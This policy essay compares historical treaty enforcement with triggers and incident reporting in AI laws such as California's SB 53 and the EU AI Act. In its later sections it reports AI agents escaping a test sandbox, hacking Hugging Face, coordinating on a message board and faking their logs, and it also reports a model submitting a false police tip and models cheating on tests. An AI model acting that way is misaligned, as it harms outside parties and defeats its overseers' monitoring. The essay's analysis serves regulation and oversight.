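The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned weapons that several countries had already developed, though large-scale germ warfare was still mostly a fear. The ban covers germs and toxins whatever their origin or method of production, unless their type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose. It therefore applied to genetically engineered germs before anyone had made one.

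But no one could check whether countries were complying. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, explains that Britain's draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both. At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its program. The program grew to 40 to 50 facilities, some of which could start producing thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order.

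The clearest early warning came in 1979, when an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Other countries could have complained to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, later admitted that the outbreak began with an accident at a military laboratory, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

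The secret came out because the director of a major Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, not through any formal procedure. American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government about the program as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991, but Mikhail Gorbachev kept denying that it existed. In 1992, Russian officials admitted that banned work had continued until March of that year, as The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban* reported. Russia agreed that September to open its military sites to visitors, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they collapsed in 1996. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014. The breach had lasted at least 17 years from the day the treaty took effect, and no one was ever penalized for it.

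Inspections would also have helped complying countries prove it. The United States ended its germ weapons program in 1969. For more than a year afterward, American agencies used a double agent to falsely tell Soviet intelligence that the program was continuing in secret. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that this operation did not affect their decision to cheat. But any Soviet leader who believed the story would have had no inspectors' reports to show it was false.

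### Lasers that blind

In 1995, a laser that could permanently blind soldiers was nearly a practical weapon. Human Rights Watch reported that the United States had at least five prototype laser weapons. The United States had sent two of them to the Gulf War in 1991, but troops did not use them. American officials were among the main opponents of a ban, but they changed their position before the final negotiations. States adopted the ban that October as a protocol to an existing weapons treaty, and it took effect in July 1998, according to Stop Killer Robots (2014).

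The protocol on blinding laser weapons, available from Legal Tools, bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so the ban still applies if a laser has other combat functions. The parties also may not transfer such weapons to anyone. The ban does not cover blinding that is a side effect of a legitimate use, such as attacking an enemy's optical equipment, and the protocol does not provide for inspections.

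Since then, there has been no confirmed use of a banned laser in battle. *New Limits on Warfare Technology* (1996) called the protocol the first ban in more than 100 years on a specific weapon before its wide deployment, but that claim overlooks the two Hague declarations. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch, which both campaign for a ban on autonomous weapons, present the protocol as a model for that ban.

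The protocol may deserve some of this praise, since it applied to weapons that armies already had. But an army gives up little by complying. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead, and the exemption lets armies use lasers to find ranges, guide bombs and disable sensors, the uses they value most.

### A nuclear reactor falls on Canada

The Liability Convention of 1972 was meant for accidents in space activities, which had done very little damage on the ground by then. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) cites a newspaper count of at least 45 cases before 1979 in which pieces of one country's rockets or satellites had turned up in another, and the only known casualty was a cow in Cuba. Under the convention, a state that launches an object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, whether or not the state was careless.

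On January 24, 1978, Kosmos 954, a Soviet satellite powered by a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered debris over parts of the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Canada's statement of claim, in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes some fragments as lethally radioactive. Search and cleanup lasted until October and cost about C$14 million.

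Canada claimed only the extra cost of the operation, C$6,041,174.70, and left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway. The Soviet Union could have disputed even this amount, because the debris had injured no one and had fallen mostly on empty land. Canada argued that making land unfit for use was damage to property, and that it had a duty to clean up before anything worse happened.

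After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, and the two governments signed the settlement on April 2, 1981. The payment covered 50 percent of Canada's claim and 21 percent of the full cost. "This is the best deal we could get," a Canadian spokesman told UPI (1981). The Soviet Union did not expressly admit liability.

Canada and the Soviet Union settled a little over three years after the satellite came down. That was quick for a claim against a superpower during the Cold War, especially since the convention provided no court that could force a payment. If the talks had failed, Canada could have asked for a claims commission, but its award would have been binding only if both countries had agreed to that. It helped that the satellite's owner was never in doubt, since the Soviet Union had registered the launch with the UN and one of the fragments had Cyrillic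 letters on it.

### CFC-11 in the wrong place

Scientists predicted in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect it in 1987, after researchers had discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica but before they had settled its cause. The treaty and its later amendments required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

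Manufacturers used CFC-11 mostly to make insulating foam. Countries were reporting almost no production of it, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling steadily. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half since 2012. Most likely, someone was releasing about 13,000 extra tons a year, probably in eastern Asia.

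Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 in foam. CFC-11 was cheaper than the legal substitutes. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. They could not trace the rest because too few stations measured the air elsewhere.

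China's government inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tons a year from their recent average, and emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their level before the increase. The response took about six or seven years, but most of that time passed before anyone knew there was a problem, and little more than a year passed after Montzka's team published.

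The treaty's compliance committee did not penalize China, so it is hard to know how much credit the treaty deserves. Embarrassment surely mattered, and the factories were also breaking Chinese law. But China had that law because of the treaty, and without it foam makers would have had no reason to hide their use of CFC-11. A fund set up under the treaty had also paid China to close its legal CFC plants.

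### Sorting the outcomes

| Rule | Outcome | Did the wording cover the event? | Could outsiders detect a breach? | Cost of complying when it mattered | Who could make a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas declaration, 1899 | Evaded at Ypres, then broken | Disputed | Yes, easily | High | No one with a court to go to |
| Balloon declaration, 1899 and 1907 | Evaded | Yes, but the main users had not joined | Yes, easily | High | No one |
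| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Broken by the Soviet Union | Yes | Only through spies, defectors or accidents | Low for the United States, apparently high for the Soviet Union | Any party, subject to a Soviet veto |
| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | Held so far, but hardly tested | No known event | In battle, probably | Low | No one |
| Liability Convention, 1972 | Held, at half the sum claimed | Mostly | Yes | Low | Canada |
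| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Broken by companies, then held | Yes | Yes, by measuring the air | Low for China, higher for foam makers | Other parties |

Whether a rule held or was never tested is partly a matter of judgment. The blinding laser protocol may have ended some weapons programs, but no army is known to have badly wanted such a laser in the middle of a war. The Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, is a clearer example of an untested rule, because submarines can move and do the same job better.

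### Why some rules held

The rules that succeeded were not worded more precisely than those that failed. The Biological Weapons Convention had the most future-proof text of the six, yet the Soviet Union broke it on the largest scale. Germany used the gap in the gas declaration as an excuse, but its lawyers also found excuses for breaking rules that had no such gap. Wording probably matters more when a court can decide what it means, as one could under most AI laws.

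Verification has a better record, but only against secret breaches. The Biological Weapons Convention lacked it, and air measurements exposed the CFC-11 emissions. Everyone knew about the gas attack at Ypres by the same evening, but the declaration against poison gas still failed. The United States kept its promise on germ weapons without inspectors.

The best explanation is that states keep rules that require little sacrifice. The Soviet Union could easily afford C$3 million, and China could close some foam factories because legal substitutes were available. By 1915 gas seemed to offer a way out of a deadlocked war, and few generals would give that up to comply with a declaration.

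This explanation can become circular, though, if the only evidence that a state valued something is that it broke a rule to get it. The Soviet program raises this problem because its purpose is unclear. Its delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, and FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even a 900-page history could not establish what the program was for. The bombing ban is better evidence because states' positions changed before any breach. They accepted the ban when aircraft were nearly useless, and most of the great powers declined to renew it once aircraft had improved. A state can therefore have much more to give up when it has to keep a promise than it did when it signed.

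Canada clearly benefited from being a named party with a right to claim. It knew it had been harmed, could prove its costs and had a government to negotiate for it. The CFC-11 case shows that a rule can work without such a claimant, since damage to the ozone layer harmed everyone and no one had costs to claim. But outsiders had to find and publish the evidence, and a government with power over the factories had to act on it.

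Fear of retaliation can sometimes enforce a rule when there is no one to bring a claim. Neither Germany nor the Western Allies used gas against the other in battle during the Second World War, although both had plenty. This was not because everyone had come to respect the Geneva Protocol. Ulf Schmidt, in the same volume as Vec, describes Winston Churchill as keen to begin chemical warfare in 1944. His military chiefs resisted, and Churchill reluctantly accepted their advice.

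With only six cases, each of these explanations is at most a reasonable bet. In the two clearest successes, complying required little sacrifice and outsiders could detect violations, so these two explanations are the best place to start.

### How far AI companies resemble treaty states

This comparison arguably makes AI rules look weaker than they are. A government can search a company's offices, fine it or shut it down, but no one has that power over a sovereign state at war. California sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face break-in, while no one could have sued Germany over Ypres. Companies also break rules for money rather than national survival, so a large enough fine might deter them. On this view, factory acts and privacy laws are better precedents for a law like SB 53.

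That objection is convincing for statutes, but much less so for pledges. The companies that signed the White House accord, much like the governments of 1899, made a promise that no court can enforce. The threat of retaliation, which gives an army a reason not to use gas first, is also less useful here, because a company that sees a rival skip its safety tests has a reason to skip its own.

In other ways, treaties were easier to comply with than AI safety commitments. Armies could give up blinding lasers and keep other lasers, but it is much harder to remove what makes an AI model dangerous and keep what makes it worth selling. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Complying with a safety commitment is therefore likely to be expensive.

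The evidence is also less clear for AI. CFC-11 is the same molecule in every laboratory, but an AI model's test results can depend heavily on how the tester words the questions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, describes model testing as an immature science. It also relays an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer biology questions, for instance, may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon.

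Most of the proposals reviewed rely on the amount of computation used to train a model, which inspectors could measure relatively easily because it depends on specialized chips from a few suppliers. Measuring computation is the closest AI equivalent to sampling the air. But the proposed limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any limit would need regular revision as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. When delegates had a similar chance to revise their ban on bombing in 1907, they let the great powers leave it.

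The CFC-11 case is probably the most useful of the six for AI. Companies broke a rule to save money, outsiders caught them without their cooperation, and a government then made them stop. But the foam makers were small firms that China could easily do without. The leading AI developers are few and very valuable, and their governments may see them as essential to competing with other countries, which would give those governments a reason not to enforce rules against them.

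## Writing a trigger that the real event will meet

The Chinese foam makers broke a rule that plainly covered what they did. Drafters of AI rules cannot be sure their rules will cover a dangerous event, because they have to describe it before anyone has seen one. If they describe it wrongly, the rule will require nothing when the event happens, even if the enforcer is willing to act and the penalty is large.

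### Four kinds of trigger

Most AI commitments take effect at a set amount of training compute, at a measured capability, after a reportable incident, or after actual harm. SB 53 uses all four triggers in different provisions.

| Trigger | How early it takes effect | How a developer might avoid it | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training ends | Training more efficiently, or misreporting the figure | Badly, as efficiency improves |
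| Measured capability | Before release, if someone tests in time | Choosing easy tests, or testing late | Fairly well, though tests need replacing |
| Reportable incident | After a failure, ideally before serious harm | Reading the definition narrowly | Depends on how closely the wording follows one imagined event |
| Realized harm | After people have suffered | Disputing the cause | Well |

A developer can estimate training compute (the computation used to train a model) in advance, so a trigger based on it can take effect before a dangerous model exists. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting the work into stages. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. Both laws depend on developers reporting honest figures. *The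 EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter in which three policy groups complained that the EU's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

Compute thresholds go out of date as training becomes more efficient. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train today is over California's threshold, but an equally capable one would take 4 × 10²⁵ next year, well under it. The leading companies would probably remain over the threshold, since they keep training larger models. The rule would stop covering the companies just behind them, whose models could by then do what had worried the drafters. California's legislators foresaw this and wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers might need a further law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert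 study behind SB 53, favored combining compute with other measures.

A capability trigger is closer to the danger. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that every company policy it studied in 2024 had one, for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons. But the trigger only works if someone runs the right test at the right time, and SB 53 lets each large developer define and assess its own thresholds. Tests also become less useful once every new model gets full marks, because the scores no longer show which model is more dangerous.

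An incident trigger doesn't require a forecast of what a model could do, because it responds to something the model has already done. It can still take effect before anyone is hurt. Its weak point is the definition, because the company is the first to decide whether an event meets it. A trigger based on realized harm is much harder to dispute, since a threshold of fifty deaths means the same thing whatever future models look like, but it takes effect only after those people have died. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that a government learns little from reports of mass harm, because it would have heard about the harm anyway.

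### When a proxy stops tracking its purpose

These triggers are all proxies. A frontier AI law exists to prevent disasters, but "a model that might cause a disaster" is too vague to apply, so drafters choose something that an official can measure or recognize. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* (Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, 2024) calls a rule misspecified when its proxy no longer serves its purpose, so that applying the rule does little good or even some harm. The idea comes from AI research, where a system trained toward a badly chosen goal may reach that goal but defeat its designers' purpose.

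A proxy can be wrong from the start or become wrong as technology changes. The gas declaration of 1899 used the word "projectiles", which was a reasonable guess at how an army would deliver gas, but Germany got around it by releasing gas from cylinders. A proxy may also be both too narrow and too broad. For example, a compute threshold may miss an efficient but dangerous model and cover a large one with no dangerous skills.

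The obvious remedy is to let an agency revise the proxy. Under SB 53, the state's technology department may only advise legislators on redefining which companies the law applies to, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The department cannot make the change itself, and its advice does not extend to what counts as an incident.

### Bank capital, a trigger with a track record

US bank regulators have worked with numerical triggers for more than thirty years. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if the bank sold everything and paid its debts, so it absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer have to. In the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, regulators let many institutions stay open after their capital had gone, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with Prompt Corrective Action, a system that requires regulators to act as a bank's capital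 falls past set ratios. These were the main ones in 2008:

| Category | Total capital / risk-weighted assets | Core capital / total assets | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | Needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | Must limit growth and submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days |
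| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Regulators must go further, for example by making it raise capital or sell itself |
| Critically undercapitalized | No separate ratio | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally take it over within 90 days |

(Risk weighting counts safe assets, such as government bonds, at less than their full value.)

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the system's record in 2011. Every bank that went through the process because of a capital shortfall during the crisis and then failed cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that never went through the process. The main reason was that capital falls only after a bank's health has declined.

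A bank's capital ratio can signal trouble late. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $6 million in core capital, so its ratio is 6 percent and it looks well capitalized. If $5 million of its loans become worthless, it still reports 6 percent until it writes them off. After the write-off, it has $1 million of capital against $95 million of assets, or about 1.1 percent, and it drops from the top category to the bottom one in a single step.

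Banks also had some control over the timing. In May 2008 IndyMac, a large California mortgage lender, received $18 million from its parent company, and its federal regulator let it count the money as if it had arrived by March 31. This kept IndyMac in the top category on paper. The bank failed in July, and the insurance fund lost more than $10 billion.

Regulators told the auditors that the system helped them close failing banks in an orderly way and encouraged other banks to raise capital. But the auditors recommended that regulators consider adding triggers tied to unsafe practices that appear before losses do. An AI law that waits for deaths or a billion dollars in damage has the same weakness as a capital ratio, because both trigger action only after the harm has begun.

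### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks and confined the models to a test environment with no internet access. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and OpenAI had told them to hack only inside the test. They got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

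KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the intruders took more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then announced it on July 16 and said an autonomous AI agent was responsible. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the agents were its own. OpenAI said they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which investigated afterward, thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

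Mission Local recounts that agents inside OpenAI's systems had been leaving messages for one another on a message board. According to METR's report, published in late August, about 1,200 agents found the board and about 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

No one was physically hurt, and the financial harm was limited. When OpenAI disclosed the incident, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. OpenAI published its account voluntarily and said it had been in touch with law enforcement. It also notified the EU's AI Office. California sued the company in November, but not for failing to report the incident under SB 53.

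### Applying SB 53

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer, under certain conditions

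A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The break-in came nowhere near that. Because it injured nobody, it could not meet the clauses on model weights or loss of control either. (The Future of Privacy Forum's summary suggests that major property damage is enough for loss of control, but the enacted clause mentions only death and bodily injury.)

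The legislators anticipated the right kind of event but set the required damage far too high for the law to cover it. Their definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. They had few examples to follow, since only China and the EU had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

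Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. Late amendments added the injury condition to the clauses on weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the bill's weakening to tech industry lobbying.

Only the deception clause can apply when no harm has occurred, and it has several elements. The first, that a frontier model be involved, is easy to meet. SB 53 defines a frontier model by the compute used to train it, so an unreleased model can qualify.

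The model must also have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena applied the clause in July, they thought it was arguable whether the agents had done this. The agents had bypassed their restrictions, but they might just have been using every available means to complete the task, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it. The faked logs largely resolve this question, because faking a log is deceptive on almost any definition and a developer relies on logs to monitor its agents.

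The deception must also happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This excludes only tests meant to provoke the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, was not trying to find out whether its agents would deceive it or attack a real business. KQED reads the exclusion as covering OpenAI's test, but Arnold and Llerena also consider this element arguably met.

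The last element is the hardest, because the model must act in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the risk somewhat, and that an intrusion with limited harm falls far short of mass casualties. The statute also doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against. The discovery that hundreds of agents would join an attack on an outside company surely shows a material increase if the baseline is what most people believed in June, but it may not if the baseline is a world that already contains models this good at hacking.

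State officials decided that the law did not apply. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That description of the law is fair, but it leaves unclear which requirement the hack failed to meet. Snow also spoke more than two weeks before METR published its report. Given the later evidence, the deception clause may well have applied, and the only serious obstacle is its requirement of increased risk.

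A report would have contained very little anyway. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. If OpenAI discovered the incident by July 21, it would have had until August 5 at the latest to report to the state an incident it had already described in public.

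### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's SB 53, so the break-in meets or fails all three definitions for the same reasons. New York's law also does not take effect until January 2027. Identical definitions are easier for companies to follow, but New York and Illinois adopted California's wording before a real event had tested it. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, which covered a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this showed an increased risk of severe harm. The state later amended the definition to match California's.

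The EU AI Act takes a different approach. Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Under the definition set out by DLA Piper (2025), an incident is serious if it leads "directly or indirectly" to any of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
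- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Hugging Face intrusion caused no deaths, and a platform for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. But an intrusion that exposed users' data could qualify, because EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Damage to a company's computer systems might also count as serious harm to property. Because the definition puts no number on "serious", it is easier to meet than California's, but it is also harder to predict whether a given incident will meet it.

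The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, is more specific. It calls for a report within five days when a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and expressly mentions cyberattacks. The break-in fits that description well.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the act required a report of the break-in but may not require one next time. Part of the uncertainty comes from an exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that nobody is sure how to treat a model that escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. OpenAI would have struggled to rely on the exemption for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had apparently been released. An escape that involved only unreleased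 models would be harder to decide.

OpenAI did report the break-in to the AI Office. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* suggests that the company may still be reading the duty narrowly, since it sent no formal report about two other incidents that seem less serious. The duty had applied since August 2025, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99* explains that the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, a few weeks after the break-in.

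### Would the vetoed bill have worked better?

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In July 2026 Wiener told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. He later told Mission Local that the break-in "would have been covered by SB 1047".

The text of SB 1047 largely supports him on reporting. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. A model acting on its own in ways no user had requested could count as an incident, as could a critical failure of technical controls, even without injury or deception. But the incident still had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53.

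It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the break-in. The bill required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thinks it could have led to mandatory measures against this kind of incident. That is possible, but a shutdown switch helps only after someone has noticed the problem, and auditors might not have expected agents to cooperate. An early draft of SB 53 also required yearly audits, according to the California State Assembly's July 2025 analysis, but the final law left them out.

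One reason Newsom gave for his veto was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security". This is a good objection to using compute thresholds as triggers, but a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

Supporters of narrow laws have a better argument, which is based on uncertainty. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving companies room to experiment by requiring disclosure instead of imposing rigid technical requirements. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too soon may lock in policies that do not work, but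 waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws.

This is a strong argument for keeping the law's demands light, but it also counts against a narrow reporting trigger. A law designed to gather evidence depends on reports, and by the state's own account, SB 53 did not require one about the most informative AI incident of the year.

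### OpenAI's request

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, and the company opposed SB 53. On August 21, 2026, it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI's proposal would define a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

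That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, and because it says "could," developers would not have to wait for the damage. But the definition is a little too closely tailored to that event. A day before OpenAI explained the break-in, it had disclosed that a different unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. If that model never came close to accessing anyone's confidential information, OpenAI's wording might not cover it. The wording also would not cover a model that deceived its developer without accessing another company's systems.

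California's legislature finished its 2026 session ten days after OpenAI's request, and no amendment to the incident definition appears to have followed by early December. In November, Singer and colleagues still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to secure. The internal framework for faster incident reporting that OpenAI announced in September is only a company policy.

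### What a false alarm costs

Broader triggers would produce more reports, most of them about nothing dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that an incident of some kind reveals a serious danger, *V* the value of learning about that danger early, and *c* the cost of responding to each incident in the way the rule requires. The requirement is worth having if

*p* × *V* > *c*

If a report costs $20,000 to write and read, and an early warning is worth $20 million, reporting pays for itself when more than one incident in a thousand is serious. If the trigger instead makes a company withdraw a product at a cost of $10 million, withdrawal is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are real. These figures are invented, but they show why a trigger for reports can be much broader than a trigger for shutdowns. Arnold and Llerena recommend wide categories for brief reports and narrow ones for more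 burdensome disclosures. The bank rules are similar, since a bank loses a privilege when it falls below 10 percent, but regulators take control only when it is near 2 percent.

The formula assumes that somebody reads each report carefully. American banks, casinos and other financial businesses must report suspicious transactions, and they risk penalties for missing one but usually not for reporting too many. They filed about 4.6 million reports in fiscal year 2023. The economist Előd Takáts compares this kind of reporting to crying wolf, because investigators struggle to find the important cases. Frontier AI developers are far fewer than banks, but their models misbehave often. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt required a report, the emergency office's staff would soon stop reading them.

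Some of these burdens are easy to reduce. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Companies could report minor events together every few months and send urgent notices only for severe ones. Drafters should not make the reporting duty depend on a company's own risk assessment unless they set minimum standards for it, because a company could otherwise avoid the duty by doing a cursory assessment.

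The best trigger for a short report is probably a fact that a company can establish within a day or so. A law could require a report whenever a model gains access to an outside computer system without its developer's permission. No one would have to decide whether the model had been deceptive or how much catastrophic risk had increased, and ordinary cheating inside a test would not count. The Hugging Face break-in would have met this trigger, and the GitHub escape apparently would have too. The law would still need a separate clause for models that deceive their developers without accessing outside systems. SB 53's clause would serve this purpose better without its increased-risk condition.

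## Finding out that the trigger has been met

Even a rule that requires a report whenever a model breaks into an outside computer has no effect until somebody notices the intrusion. The developer is usually best placed to notice, because it runs the model and keeps the logs, but it also has the most to lose from reporting what it finds.

### Why outsiders hear late

A developer that reports a dangerous incident may face lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, all of which a rival avoids by keeping quiet about a similar one. Some reasons for silence are good ones. An account of how an agent escaped could help attackers if the developer has not yet fixed the flaw, and early accounts are often wrong.

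A company may also prefer not to check whether the trigger has been met. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research that found a habit of "strategic overlooking" despite formal compliance with the rules in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They also argue that openness can benefit a company, because thorough records can reduce its legal liability and make insurance easier to get. That incentive is weak for a company whose records would show that it ignored warnings.

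The victim of the Hugging Face break-in knew about it before the developer did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* recounts that the attack lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. Hugging Face, a technology company, was able to spot the intrusion and work out that an AI agent was behind it, but many other victims would not be able to.

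The Philadelphia police, for example, had the evidence of another incident from the start but did not recognize it. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and presumably nothing in it pointed to Anthropic. Fortune reported in October, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*, that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The tip did little harm, but detectives might have believed a more convincing one.

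California alleges a much wider gap between what a developer knows and what it tells the public. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both figures are right, the company had disclosed at most about a third of them.

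The state has not proved these figures in court. AiSeek's *California Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents, Citing at Least 80 Loss-of-Control Events* (2026) cautions that California describes the 80 both as losses of control and as cyber-related events, which may not be the same count. The count also doesn't show how many of the incidents were dangerous. OpenAI replies that it is strengthening its safeguards and transparency, and objects to being singled out. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident so narrowly that the company probably didn't have to report most of the incidents under that law.

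### Where the time goes

Two more dates help to show what causes the response lag, the wait from the harm (*H*) to the first effective enforcement (*E*). Let *D* be the date when the developer discovers the harm, and *T* the date when someone with the power to enforce the rule learns of it. Then:

response lag = (*D* − *H*) + (*T* − *D*) + (*E* − *T*)

A reporting deadline limits only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. Suppose a developer takes 60 days to discover a reportable incident, about as long as the false tip went unreported. With a 15-day deadline, the state would hear about it by day 75. A one-day deadline would move that to day 61, cutting the wait by less than a fifth. If the developer instead discovered the incident in 30 days, the state would hear by day 45, even with the 15-day deadline.

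For the Hugging Face break-in, the first two terms were short. The attack and OpenAI's disclosure both happened in July, and no court had ordered OpenAI to change anything by early December, so nearly all of the delay has come after officials knew about the attack. Officials could not begin to act on an incident that OpenAI never disclosed.

### Reports the law requires

Under SB 53, developers usually have 15 days to report to California's Office of Emergency Services, but they must send urgent reports within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. New York's law will allow 72 hours when it takes effect in January 2027.

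On December 7, 2026, a California legislator introduced AB 1, a bill to tighten SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that the bill would shorten the deadlines and expand the definition of a critical safety incident to cover the summer's losses of control.

| Rule | Status | Usual deadline | Urgent deadline |
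|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
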